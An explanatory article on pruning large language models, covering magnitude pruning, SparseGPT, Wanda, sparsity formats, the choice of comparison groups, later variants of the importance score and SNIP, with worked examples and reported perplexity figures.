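# Pruning large language models, and what it shows about where their abilities are stored

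## What does it mean to prune a language model?

Pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by removing parts of it. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, those parts are mostly *weights* (also called parameters), which are numbers that the model learned during training and that stay fixed afterwards. Pruning a weight means setting it to zero. Language models tolerate a lot of pruning. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) zeroed about 60% of the weights of OPT-175B, a Meta model with 175 billion weights, in under four and a half hours and with no further training. The pruned model predicted text almost as well as the original.

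Most people prune a language model so that it takes less memory and compute to run. Some researchers use the same methods to study the model's abilities. If a few weights matter for one ability and not for others, pruning might show where in the model that ability is stored.

### Weights, layers and the running sum

Most weights belong to *linear layers*. A linear layer turns one list of numbers into another. Its weights form a table, or matrix, with one row for each output and one column for each input. To get an output, the layer multiplies every input by the weight in that output's row and adds up the products:

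output *i* = W*i*1 × input 1 + W*i*2 × input 2 + …

Suppose a tiny layer has three inputs and two outputs, and its rows of weights are (2, 0.1, −1) and (0.5, 3, 1). If the inputs are 1, 10 and 2, the first output is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 and the second is 0.5 + 30 + 2 = 32.5. If the 0.1 is set to zero, the first output drops from 1 to 0 and the second doesn't change, because a weight affects only the output of its own row. Real layers work the same way but are much larger. A typical matrix in LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2023 and that pruning researchers use very often, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so nearly 17 million weights. The numbers that flow through these matrices are called *activations*, and unlike the weights, they change with every text.

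LLaMA-2-7B is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of 4,096 numbers for each one. That list starts a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The model then applies 32 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Each part computes an update from the current sum and adds it to that sum. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formally describes the state after any layer as the initial list plus every update so far, and this sum as the only channel through which one component can affect a later one. A last matrix turns the final sum into a probability for each possible next token.

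Each part of a language model only adds something to a running sum, so a researcher can delete a whole part and the rest will still run. The deletion slightly changes the sum, though, and that error passes into every later part.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each layer has many *attention heads*, each with four weight matrices, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) labels queries, keys, values and output. The query matrix produces a short list of numbers at the current position, and the head compares it with the lists that the key matrix produced at this position and all earlier ones. Where the lists match well, the head takes more of what the value matrix produced there. The output matrix turns the resulting blend into an update for the running sum.

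The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) treats every position separately. It expands that position's list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple non-linear function, and shrinks the result back. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, MLPs hold about two-thirds of a model's weights and attention holds the other third. The dimensions of LLaMA-2-7B match this split, with about 135 million weights per layer in the MLP and 67 million in attention. Pruning methods usually target the MLP and attention matrices. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method called Wanda, prunes only the linear layers between the opening lookup table and the final matrix, and reports that these layers hold around 99% of the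 weights.

### What goes, and how to measure the damage

*Sparsity* is the share of weights that are zero. Where the zeros may fall also matters. *Unstructured* pruning can remove any individual weight. *N:M* pruning limits how many weights remain in each small group of consecutive weights. For example, 2:4 keeps at most two of every four, while 4:8 keeps at most four of every eight, which gives the same sparsity with slightly more freedom in choosing which weights to keep. *Structured* pruning removes whole neurons, heads or layers, leaving an ordinary, smaller model. In *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (2026) used it to cut a Polish-language model from 11.04 billion weights to 7.35 billion. They then trained the smaller model to match the larger one's output probabilities. It recovered about 90% of the larger model's performance and generated output up to 50% faster.

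A pruning method gives each weight (or each neuron, head or layer) an *importance score* and removes those with the lowest scores within some *comparison group*, which might be one row, one matrix or the whole model. The simplest score is the size of the weight. Most modern scores also depend on the model's activations or gradients, which researchers record while running a small set of texts, the *calibration data*, through the model. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web text.

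The most common way to check a pruned model is to measure its *perplexity*. The researcher feeds the model some text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. Lower is better: a perfect predictor would score 1, and a score of 5 means that the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, Sun and colleagues measured 5.68 for the intact LLaMA-7B (the predecessor of LLaMA-2-7B). After Wanda had zeroed half the weights, perplexity was 7.26 with unstructured pruning, 8.57 with 4:8 and 11.53 with 2:4. All three pruned models have the same number of zeros, but perplexity is higher when the pattern puts tighter limits on where the zeros can go.

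Papers also report accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks. Sun and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tasks from the LM Harness, a testing toolkit by the research group EleutherAI. The tasks include yes/no questions about a passage and school science questions. They are *zero-shot*, meaning that the prompt contains no worked examples. In tests like these, the toolkit normally compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers and picks the most probable one, so the model doesn't write any text. The score measures whether the model still ranks a right answer above a few wrong ones. It is weak evidence of whether the model can write a coherent page or carry a calculation through ten steps.

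A ruined model can also score well above zero on multiple-choice tasks, because guessing earns points. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for LLaMA-2-7B with its smallest 90% of weights removed. Its perplexity was around 48,000, which is worse than picking tokens evenly from its 32,000-token vocabulary. It still averaged 33% on seven multiple-choice tasks, about what guessing earns when questions have two to four options. The intact model averaged 60%.

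### Why zeros save nothing by themselves

The practical reason to prune a model is to save memory and make it run faster. A model with 175 billion weights at 16 bits each takes at least 320 GB, which Frantar and Alistarh say requires five high-end GPUs (the chips that run these models). Home users have the same problem with smaller models. LLaMA-2-13B needs about 26 GB, but a top consumer card, the RTX 4090, has 24.

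Speed is mostly a memory problem too, because the chip has to fetch all the weights again for each new token. *MACKO* (Macko and Boža, 2025) reports that an RTX 4090 can perform about 80 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to move one byte, while multiplying a matrix by a list of inputs needs only about one operation per byte. The arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time, and a model with fewer weights to move should run faster.

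A weight set to zero still takes up 16 bits in memory, and ordinary hardware still multiplies by it. To save memory or computation, the software must store only the surviving weights, along with their positions. Macko and Boža calculate how much space this takes. In a standard format, each surviving 16-bit weight is stored with a 16-bit column number, so if a fraction *d* of the weights survives, the matrix takes *d* × (16 + 16)/16 = 2*d* of its original space. At 50% sparsity, that equals the original size. With 32-bit column numbers at the same sparsity, the pruned matrix is 50% larger than the full one.

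GPUs also handle scattered zeros poorly, because they get their speed from reading and multiplying large regular blocks. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021), at the chip maker NVIDIA, judged that unstructured pruning gives a negligible speedup and sometimes a slowdown, even with 95% of the weights removed.

A 2:4 pattern sets two of every four weights to zero. Two bits are enough to record each remaining weight's position in its group, so four 16-bit weights shrink from 64 bits to 36. NVIDIA built circuits that skip the multiplications by zero, for up to twice the throughput. According to NVIDIA, the circuits in its Ampere and Hopper chips require the 2:4 pattern, so they don't speed up other arrangements of zeros. In practice the speedup is smaller than 2×. Sun and colleagues measured about 1.6× on the linear layers of LLaMA-65B and 1.24× for LLaMA-7B end to end.

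Macko and Boža changed the storage format instead. Their format records the distance from one surviving weight to the next in four bits, and where a gap is too long for four bits, it stores an extra zero partway. Each stored weight then takes 20 bits instead of 16, so a model at 50% sparsity needs about 0.5 × 20/16, or 62.5%, of the original space. With LLaMA-2-7B, pruned by Wanda to 50%, the format reduced memory use by 1.5× and produced output 1.5× faster. So for most of its history, unstructured pruning of language models at 50% gave good published results but very little practical benefit, and that changed only in late 2025. Savings grow with sparsity. Randrianantenaina and colleagues cite 4.6× less memory and 2.5× lower delay for a 90%-sparse LLaMA-2-7B in the same format, though keeping a model usable at 90% is much harder.

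### From retraining to one-shot pruning

Pruning is decades older than language models. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, pruned a network that recognised handwritten zip-code digits. They used the second derivative of the error (how sharply the error curves as a weight changes) to estimate how much deleting each weight would raise the error, then deleted the least important weights and retrained. The retrained network performed almost as before with about 60% of its 2,578 free weights gone. The full set of second derivatives has an entry for every pair of weights, 6.5 million even in this small network, so they kept only the entries that pair each weight with itself. Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, showed that this shortcut often picks the wrong weight. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full set and adjusts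 the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. They also warned against simply deleting the smallest weights, because "small weights can be necessary for low error", as the 0.1 was in the matrix above. That simpler method became popular anyway. Han and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, trained the image classifier AlexNet, removed its small weights and retrained the rest, which cut it from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. This method is called *magnitude pruning*, and later work still uses it as the baseline.

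Those results depended heavily on retraining, which took a long time. AlexNet took 75 hours to train and another 173 to retrain after pruning. The recipe that Mishra and colleagues proposed for 2:4 sparsity repeats the original training from start to finish. That is practical for a network that trains over a weekend, but for a model with billions of weights, training is the main expense, and hardly anyone who wants a smaller copy can afford to do it twice.

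The alternatives also had problems. Optimal Brain Surgeon uses a full set of second derivatives, which would have about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Newer methods avoided full retraining by repairing one layer at a time, but Frantar and Alistarh note that even AdaPrune, one of the faster ones, took a few hours on a model with 1.3 billion weights. At that rate, a model with 175 billion weights would take several weeks. Magnitude pruning without retraining takes almost no time, but on OPT-175B it preserved accuracy only until 10% of the weights were removed, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

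SparseGPT and Wanda, which followed a few months later and needs far less computation, are both *one-shot* methods. They choose which weights to remove in a single pass over the model, using calibration data and no retraining. Retraining has since returned for very high sparsity, in forms that need less computation than before. Randrianantenaina and colleagues remove weights over 32 stages and train a small set of corrections to the remaining weights between stages, which lets them remove 90% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights on a single GPU. At 50–60% sparsity, one-shot pruning still works well without retraining.

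### Pruning as a lesion experiment

Neurologists have long learned about the brain from injuries. When a patient loses a particular region and a particular skill, the doctor infers a link. Researchers can study a neural network in a similar way, by switching off a component to see what the model can no longer do. The general term for this is *ablation*.

Researchers have used pruning to study networks from the start. Le Cun and colleagues plotted the importance of every weight in a digit recogniser and found, to their surprise, that they could remove its entire second-to-last layer. This halved the number of weights and slightly reduced the network's errors on test digits. Hassibi and Stork took a network that had learned a logical rule and pruned it from 58 weights to 14. They hoped that people would be able to read the rule off networks this small.

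To study where a language model's abilities are stored, researchers usually remove the weights with the highest importance scores instead of the lowest. They compute the scores on texts that exercise one ability, such as arithmetic, and set the top-scoring weights to zero. If the model then fails at arithmetic but keeps its other abilities, those weights had something to do with arithmetic. It is harder to say what more the result shows.

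A set of weights is *necessary* for an ability if the ability fails when a researcher removes that set and keeps the rest. It is *sufficient* if the ability survives when the researcher keeps that set and removes the rest. In a room lit by two lamps on the same fuse, for example, the fuse is necessary for light but not sufficient, because a fuse alone lights nothing. One lamp together with the fuse and its wiring is sufficient, but neither lamp is necessary while the other one works.

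By these definitions, ordinary compression tests sufficiency. If a model at 50% sparsity still answers science questions, the remaining half of its weights is sufficient for those questions, and the deleted half was not necessary. The deleted half might also have been sufficient on its own, but to find out, researchers would have to keep that half and delete the other.

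## How do magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda choose which weights to remove?

The three methods differ mainly in how they score a weight's importance. Magnitude pruning uses only the size of the weight. Wanda also uses the size of the input that the weight multiplies. SparseGPT also accounts for how that input relates to the layer's other inputs, and it adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each removal.

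### The goal: keep each layer's output the same

An ideal pruning method would remove the set of weights whose removal does the least harm to the model's predictions, but a model with billions of weights has far too many possible sets to search. SparseGPT and Wanda instead prune one linear layer at a time. They run calibration texts through the model, record the inputs that reach the layer, and zero a given share of its weights in a way that should keep its outputs close to the original ones. If every layer's outputs stay nearly the same for the same inputs, the whole model should behave nearly as before.

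"Close" here means a small squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original and pruned outputs, taken over every token and every output. Frantar and Alistarh try to minimise this error by choosing which weights to zero and what values to give the others. Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for a large layer, and every practical method approximates the solution.

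The squared error has a convenient form. Each output depends only on its own row of weights, so a method can treat every row as a separate problem. Let X be the record of the layer's inputs, with one row for each calibration token and one column for each input. If a method changes a row of weights by a list of amounts δ, the squared error for that row is

‖Xδ‖² = δᵀ(XᵀX)δ

Here XᵀX is a table with one row and one column per input. Its entry for inputs *j* and *k* is the sum, over all tokens, of input *j* times input *k*. The diagonal entries measure how large each input is, and the others measure how much two inputs vary together. The table is the same for every row of weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs it has about 17 million entries, far fewer than the table that Optimal Brain Surgeon would need for a whole model.

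### The three scores

For the weight W*ij*, which connects input *j* to output *i*, the scores are:

- Magnitude: |W*ij*|
- SparseGPT: W*ij*² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]*jj*
- Wanda: |W*ij*| × ‖X*j*‖₂

In Wanda's score, ‖X*j*‖₂ is the *L2 norm* of input *j*, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all calibration tokens. In SparseGPT's score, λI adds a small constant λ to each diagonal entry of XᵀX so that the matrix always has an inverse. The subscript *jj* means the *j*-th diagonal entry of that inverse.

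If a method removes W*ij* and changes nothing else, δ is −W*ij* in position *j* and zero elsewhere. The error formula then gives W*ij*² × ‖X*j*‖², which is the square of Wanda's score. Ilin and Richtárik (2026) point out in *QK-Wanda* that this is the exact error from removing one weight. Wanda is approximate when it removes many weights at once, because it treats their separate errors as if they added up.

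SparseGPT's score also measures the error from removing one weight, but after SparseGPT adjusts the rest of the row to minimize that error. With λ at zero, dividing 1 by the *j*-th diagonal entry of the inverse gives the squared size of the part of input *j* that no weighted mixture of the other inputs can reproduce. If the other inputs can fully reproduce input *j*, that part is zero and removing the weight adds no error.

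Sun and colleagues derive Wanda's score from SparseGPT's by simplifying it. Start from

W*ij*² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]*jj*

and set λ to zero, which leaves W*ij*² / [(XᵀX)⁻¹]*jj*. Next, replace every off-diagonal entry of XᵀX with zero. The table now has only the squared norms ‖X*j*‖² on its diagonal, and to invert such a table you just invert each diagonal entry. The score becomes

W*ij*² / (1/‖X*j*‖²) = W*ij*² × ‖X*j*‖² = (|W*ij*| × ‖X*j*‖)²

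Taking the square root of the scores doesn't change the order of the weights, so this ranking is the same as Wanda's. Le Cun and colleagues made the same simplification in 1989 by ignoring the second derivatives that pair one weight with another. Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as a revival of that method, applied to each neuron's output instead of the whole network's error. If we also assume that all the inputs have the same norm, the norm multiplies every score equally, so only the size of each weight affects the ranking, as in magnitude pruning.

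Wanda saves a lot of time by skipping the matrix inverse that SparseGPT computes. The number of steps needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of the layer's width, while the number of multiplications Wanda needs grows only with the square. Sun and colleagues timed the scoring of LLaMA-7B's weights at 203 seconds for SparseGPT and 0.54 seconds for Wanda, not counting the pass through the model that collects the activations.

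### One row by hand

Take one output with four inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Norm of the input | 30 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Wanda score | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

At 50% sparsity, each method removes two of the four weights. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest, 0.2 and 0.1. Wanda removes 0.1 and the largest weight in the row, 0.9. It keeps 0.2 because that weight multiplies an input 30 times larger than the one 0.9 multiplies.

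If the inputs are uncorrelated, meaning that the off-diagonal entries of XᵀX are all zero, the squared errors from removing each weight add up, and each one is the square of that weight's Wanda score. Magnitude pruning's squared error is then 6.0² + 0.8² = 36.64, and Wanda's is 0.9² + 0.8² = 1.45. The squared size of the whole output is 38.45, so magnitude pruning's error is about 95% of it and Wanda's about 4%. SparseGPT would make the same choice as Wanda here, since with uncorrelated inputs and a negligible λ its scores are the squares of Wanda's.

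If the inputs are correlated, the errors can reinforce or cancel each other. Wanda's two removals change the output by amounts of size 0.9 and 0.8, so the combined squared error could be anything from 0.1² = 0.01 to 1.7² = 2.89. For magnitude pruning, the range is 5.2² = 27.04 to 6.8² = 46.24. Wanda's choice always gives a much smaller error than magnitude pruning's here, but it might not be the best one available. For example, the effects of removing the second and third weights might nearly cancel, giving an even smaller error, and Wanda's scores don't reflect that.

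### Why magnitude pruning fails on language models

Real models can have more extreme values than the 30 in this example. Sun and colleagues designed Wanda around a finding by Dettmers and colleagues (2022) that in language models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few activations are roughly 100 times larger than typical ones. These outliers occur at a few fixed positions in the list of numbers that the model carries for each token, and zeroing them badly damages the model's predictions.

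A weight of 0.01 on an outlier input can therefore matter as much as a weight of 1 on an ordinary input. Magnitude pruning scores the small weight a hundred times lower and removes it early. Sun and colleagues found that magnitude pruning at only 20% sparsity raised OPT-13B's perplexity from 10.13 to about 9,000, while Wanda at the same sparsity left it at 10.07.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights by magnitude in two ways, either ranking all the weights in each matrix together or separately ranking the weights that multiply each input. The second method never compares a weight on an outlier with a weight on an ordinary input, and every input keeps half of its weights. Perplexity was 17.29 with the first method and 8.86 with the second.

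Outliers probably aren't the whole explanation, because magnitude pruning works fairly well on some very large models. At 50% sparsity, LLaMA-65B had a perplexity of 5.90 with magnitude pruning and 4.57 with Wanda, while LLaMA-13B had 20.21 and 6.15. If outliers appear in all models above a certain size, something else must determine how much harm ignoring them does.

### When two inputs are the same

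Wanda's shortcut fails when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose a row has two identical inputs, each with weight 1, so its output is twice the shared input. A method can delete one weight without changing the output if it raises the other from 1 to 2.

If each input has a norm of 10, Wanda gives both weights a score of 10. It therefore ranks them above any weight with a score of 9, including weights that nothing else in the row could replace. If Wanda deletes one of the pair, the other stays at 1 and the output halves. The squared error is 10² = 100, out of a squared output of 20² = 400.

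SparseGPT uses all four entries of XᵀX, each of which is 100. With λ = 1, the table it inverts has 101 on the diagonal and 100 elsewhere, and each diagonal entry of the inverse is 101/201, or about 0.50. SparseGPT's score for each weight is therefore 1²/0.50, or about 2, and it approaches zero as λ does. Wanda's squared score for each weight is 100.

SparseGPT then repairs the row, with a formula from Optimal Brain Surgeon. Write H for XᵀX + λI. When weight *m* goes, every other weight *k* in the row changes by

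−W*m* × [H⁻¹]*km* / [H⁻¹]*mm*

In this example the remaining weight rises by 100/101, from 1 to 1.99. With a smaller λ it would be closer to 2.

Removing the first weight leaves the second weight's input without a duplicate, so the score for removing the second jumps from about 2 to about 400. A low SparseGPT score therefore shows that the other weights in the row could make up for a weight's loss at that moment, not that the weight does nothing. A weight with a high Wanda score may still be dispensable, because the score ignores duplicate inputs.

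SparseGPT's repair of the surviving weights also affects what we can learn about the original model from the pruned one. Wanda leaves every surviving weight as it was, so if the pruned model still has an ability, a subset of the original weights was sufficient for it. Sun and colleagues similarly note that Wanda finds sparse networks that exist exactly inside the original model, whereas SparseGPT finds only networks close to it. When a model pruned by SparseGPT keeps an ability, the changes to its weights may be part of the reason.

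### How SparseGPT repairs a large matrix

An exact repair would be far too slow for a whole matrix. Each row loses a different set of weights, so each would need its own inverse, which means 4,096 inverses for a matrix with 4,096 rows. SparseGPT avoids this by working through the columns from left to right. When it removes a weight, it adjusts only the weights further to the right in the same row. At each column, the weights it can still change are therefore in the same positions in every row, so all the rows can share one inverse. SparseGPT computes each new inverse from the previous one in a single fast step. The repair is weaker than an exact one, because a weight near the right-hand edge has few others left to make up for its loss.

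SparseGPT chooses which weights to remove in blocks of 128 columns. It scores the weights in a block using their current values, including any adjustments from earlier blocks, and marks the lowest-scoring ones. It then carries out the removals and repairs before moving on to the next block. Choosing across a whole block lets SparseGPT take many weights from one column and few from the next. Frantar and Alistarh preferred this to the simpler rule of removing the same share of every column, because language models have a few inputs that are far more sensitive than the rest, and those inputs need to keep more of their weights.

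Wanda skips this repair, and at 50% sparsity it seems to lose little by doing so. When Sun and colleagues added a repair step to Wanda on LLaMA-7B, perplexity was 7.32, compared with 7.26 without it. At 70% sparsity the repair cut perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, but the model was still badly damaged, since the intact one scores 5.68.

More recent work has found larger gains from much simpler repairs. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that was asked to fix a failing pruning method. While diagnosing the failure, the agent noticed that pruning shrinks the output of some rows by more than half and of others by less than 10%. It proposed rescaling the surviving weights to restore the balance across rows and columns, which takes about ten lines of code. On five models of 125 million to 9 billion weights, this lowered perplexity by 18–50% after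 pruning by Wanda or a related method, RIA, and achieved 92% of the improvement possible with the best repair. The agent tested the larger models only at 60% sparsity, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that repair adds nothing to Wanda on LLaMA-7B at 50%. But it suggests that a good part of the damage from Wanda comes from leaving the surviving weights at the wrong scale.

### Which weights compete with each other

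The choice of comparison group matters almost as much as the score. Wanda's group is a single row: at 50% sparsity it removes the lowest-scoring half of the weights that feed each output. Sun and colleagues tested all three scores with several comparison groups on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, without repairing any weights. The perplexities were:

| Score | Whole matrix | One column (same input) | 128 columns | One row (same output) |
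|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 8.86 | 16.82 | 13.41 |
| SparseGPT | 7.91 | 8.86 | 8.02 | 7.41 |
| Wanda | 7.95 | 8.86 | 8.12 | 7.26 |

All three scores give 8.86 when each weight is compared only with others in its column. Every weight in a column multiplies the same input, so the input-dependent parts of the scores are equal and each method ranks by magnitude. In the last column of the table, Wanda does slightly better than SparseGPT's more thorough score. One likely reason is that SparseGPT's score assumes a repair that this test left out, so it underestimates the damage from removing weights whose inputs overlap with others.

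Comparing weights within rows works better than comparing them across the whole matrix for every score in the table, and with Wanda's score it also works better on the OPT and BLOOM families. For OPT-2.7B at 50% sparsity, perplexity was 22.66 with the whole matrix and 14.22 with rows. The gap grows as more weights are removed. *DLP* (2025) reports that at 70% sparsity, row-by-row comparison gave LLaMA-7B a perplexity 18.56 points lower. This is odd because a whole-matrix comparison can choose any set of weights that a row-by-row comparison can, and many others, so the total score of the weights it removes is never higher. Its worse results suggest that this total is a poor measure of damage.

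Sun and colleagues conclude that language models need roughly equal pruning across outputs. Comparing scores across the whole matrix can remove nearly all of an output's weights if their scores are low. This adds little squared error because the output was small to begin with, but later layers may depend heavily on it.

Comparing weights within rows doesn't have the same advantage in image classifiers. Sun and colleagues pruned ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and DeiT-B, a transformer, and comparing weights across the whole matrix worked slightly better for both. DeiT-B has the same basic architecture as a language model, so the transformer architecture can't explain why rows work better in language models. Sun and colleagues offer no further explanation. Wanda's score still beat magnitude on both classifiers, most clearly at 70% and 80% sparsity.

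Whether it is better to compare weights within rows or across whole matrices also depends on the language model. Ilin and Richtárik pruned only the query and key matrices of three large models, at 80% sparsity. Switching from rows to whole matrices improved perplexity for Llama-2-70B (4.55 to 4.13) and Qwen2.5-72B (4.55 to 4.31), but made it much worse for Llama-3.1-70B (4.98 to 17.69). Comparing within rows is a safe default for these models, but not always the best choice.

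Because Wanda compares weights only within a row, multiplying every score in a row by the same positive number doesn't change which weights it removes. Scaling the scores by how much each output matters therefore has no effect. *F-WANDA* (Himanshu Mishra, 2026) instead varies the number of weights kept in each row. It uses a single backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) to estimate how strongly the model's prediction error responds to each output, and it keeps more weights for sensitive outputs. Wanda's score still decides which weights to keep within each row. On LLaMA-2-7B at 50% sparsity, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 41.5% with Wanda to 43.1%. That's a small gain from a single run, and Mishra tested only LLaMA-2 models. The method also can't help with 2:4 sparsity, where the pattern already fixes how many weights each row keeps.

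### From the first layer to the last

With the score and the comparison group settled, Wanda prunes a model as follows:

1. Take the 128 calibration passages from C4. With passages of 2,048 tokens, this comes to about 262,000 tokens.
2. Run them through the first transformer layer and record the norm of every input to each of its matrices.
3. Multiply the size of each weight by the norm of its input, sort the scores within each row, and zero the lowest-scoring share. At 50% sparsity, a row of 4,096 weights loses 2,048. For 2:4 sparsity, do the same within every group of four consecutive weights.
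4. Run the passages through the pruned layer, and use the results as the inputs to the next layer. Repeat until the last layer.

Because of step 4, Wanda scores each layer with the inputs it will receive in the pruned model, which already contain the errors from earlier layers. The score of a weight in the last layer therefore depends on what Wanda removed before it. SparseGPT works through the layers in the same order. Both methods usually remove the same share of weights from every matrix they prune.

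Wanda needs very little calibration data. On LLaMA-2-7B, Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.53 for Wanda with one calibration passage and 6.45 with 128. For SparseGPT, the figures were 8.63 and 6.53. Wanda has to estimate only one number per input, while SparseGPT has to estimate XᵀX and then invert it. A single passage has only a few thousand tokens, but one of the MLP matrices in each layer has 11,008 inputs. With fewer tokens than inputs, XᵀX has no inverse until SparseGPT adds λ.

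The kind of calibration text matters as well as the amount, because both methods judge a weight's importance on that text. SparseGPT is again the more sensitive method. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compares several calibration sets for pruning LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity. With SparseGPT, the pruned model's score ranged from 39.99 with C4 to 58.78 with a balanced mixture of sources. With Wanda, it ranged only from 34.01 to 38.45. SparseGPT is probably more sensitive because it uses the texts both to score the weights and to set new values for those it keeps, although the comparison doesn't test this directly. Both methods were sensitive on Qwen2.5-7B, where switching from C4 to the balanced mixture changed Wanda's score by 13.93 points and SparseGPT's by 23.89.

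### Newer versions of the score

Several newer methods follow Wanda's procedure but change the score. *STADE* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Alyoussef and colleagues, 2025) replaces the norm of each input with its standard deviation, which measures how much the input varies around its average. Suppose an input equals 5 on every calibration token and its weight is 0.3. The weight adds 1.5 to the output every time, so deleting it and adding a constant 1.5 to the output changes nothing. Over 262,000 tokens, Wanda would give this weight a large score of about 768, while STADE would give it zero. A constant added to an output is called a *bias*, and it works like a weight on an input that always equals 1. A constant input therefore duplicates the bias, and STADE handles this one kind of duplicate without inverting a matrix.

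The same derivation explains why Sun and colleagues found, by trial and error, that the L2 norm worked better than other measures of an input's size. They guessed that this was because it is smoother. The derivation gives the L2 norm if the goal is a small squared error and the output has no bias to adjust.

STADE uses the standard deviation only for matrices whose inputs don't come straight from a normalisation step (a rescaling of activations that keeps them in a stable range). For the others it keeps Wanda's score, assuming that normalised inputs average zero, which would make the two scores equivalent. But when Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues pruned only the value matrices of LLaMA-7B, which take normalised inputs, to 80% sparsity, perplexity was 8.40 with Wanda's score and 689.74 with the standard deviation. The two scores clearly chose different weights, so these inputs can't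 all have averaged zero. Where STADE does use the standard deviation, the benefit is small at moderate sparsity. For the last matrix of each MLP, perplexity at 50% sparsity was 5.97 with the standard deviation and 5.99 with Wanda's score, and at 90% it was 37.10 and 44.37.

Ilin and Richtárik's QK-Wanda scores query and key weights with the aim of preserving the dot products between queries and keys, rather than the queries and keys themselves. An attention head uses its queries and keys only through these dot products, so an error in a query coordinate hardly matters if the matching key coordinate is always close to zero. QK-Wanda therefore multiplies the squared Wanda score of each query weight by the squared norm of the matching key coordinate, and does the reverse for key weights. This multiplies every score in a row by the same constant, which doesn't change the ranking within the row.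 QK-Wanda therefore drops Wanda's rule of removing an equal share of weights from each row, and ranks all the query and key weights in a layer together.

Ilin and Richtárik tested this on 15 models at nine levels of sparsity, pruning only the queries and keys. The error in the query–key products was lower than with Wanda in 133 of the 135 cases, but perplexity on WikiText was lower in only 103. On Llama-2-70B at 80% sparsity, perplexity was 3.63, compared with 4.55 for Wanda and 3.32 for the intact model. On Llama-3.1-70B, the error was 3.27%, compared with 5.27% for Wanda, but perplexity was 18.89, compared with 4.98. Preserving a layer's intermediate results more accurately can evidently make the whole model worse, so the goal SparseGPT and Wanda share is only a proxy for preserving the model's performance.

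*MOONSHOT* (Afriat, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compares that stand-in with its main rival, an estimate of how much each removal would raise the model's training loss (its error in predicting text). On Llama-3.2-1B at 50% sparsity, Wanda did better with the loss estimate, with a perplexity on C4 of 30.48 instead of 35.71. SparseGPT did better with its original goal of preserving layer outputs, at 27.15 instead of 29.14. The paper's own method adds the two measures together. For language models, putting nine-tenths of the emphasis on layer outputs and one-tenth on the loss estimate worked well at every sparsity tested.

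## How does SNIP use gradients to score weights?

SNIP uses *gradients* to estimate how much removing a weight would change a model's final loss (its error on a chosen set of examples). A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes and everything else stays fixed. SparseGPT and Wanda, by contrast, only try to preserve the output of one layer at a time. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) designed SNIP to prune image classifiers before training. Safety researchers have since applied it to trained language models to look for the weights behind a particular behaviour.

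### A switch on every connection

Before training, a network's weights are random, so their sizes are a poor guide to which ones it will need. Lee and colleagues wanted a measure of each connection's importance that didn't depend on training. They multiplied each weight *w* by an imaginary switch *c*, which is 1 when the connection works normally and 0 when it is removed.

The most direct way to test a connection is to set its switch to 0 and measure the change in loss. This takes a separate run through the examples for each connection, which means millions of runs even for a small network. Lee and colleagues instead let the switches take values between 0 and 1, and calculate how fast the loss changes as each switch starts to move away from 1. One forward pass and one backward pass give this rate for every switch. They ignore the sign of the rate, because a connection with a large effect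 in either direction could matter for later training. They then keep the connections with the largest rates across the whole network, remove the rest, and train what remains in the usual way.

The switches don't have to be built, because the rate can be computed from the weight's ordinary gradient *g*. Moving the switch by a small amount *t* moves the effective weight by *t* × *w*, which changes the loss by *t* × *w* × *g*, so the rate per unit of switch is *w* × *g*. For a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.4, lowering the switch from 1 to 0.99 lowers the effective weight by 0.005 and the loss by 0.002, which is 0.2 per unit of switch, or 0.5 × 0.4. SNIP's score is the absolute value of this product. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) implement SNIP in this form in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*.

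In its first tests, SNIP removed most of a network's weights with little effect on accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with 267,000 weights had an error rate of 1.7% before pruning, 1.6% with 95% of its weights removed and 2.4% with 98% removed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, Lee and colleagues cut a VGG network from 15 million weights to 449,000, and its error rate went from 8.26% to 8.00%. The method does need starting weights whose scale suits the size of each layer. A small pruned recurrent network had an error rate of 1.8% with such weights and 47.6% with plain random ones.

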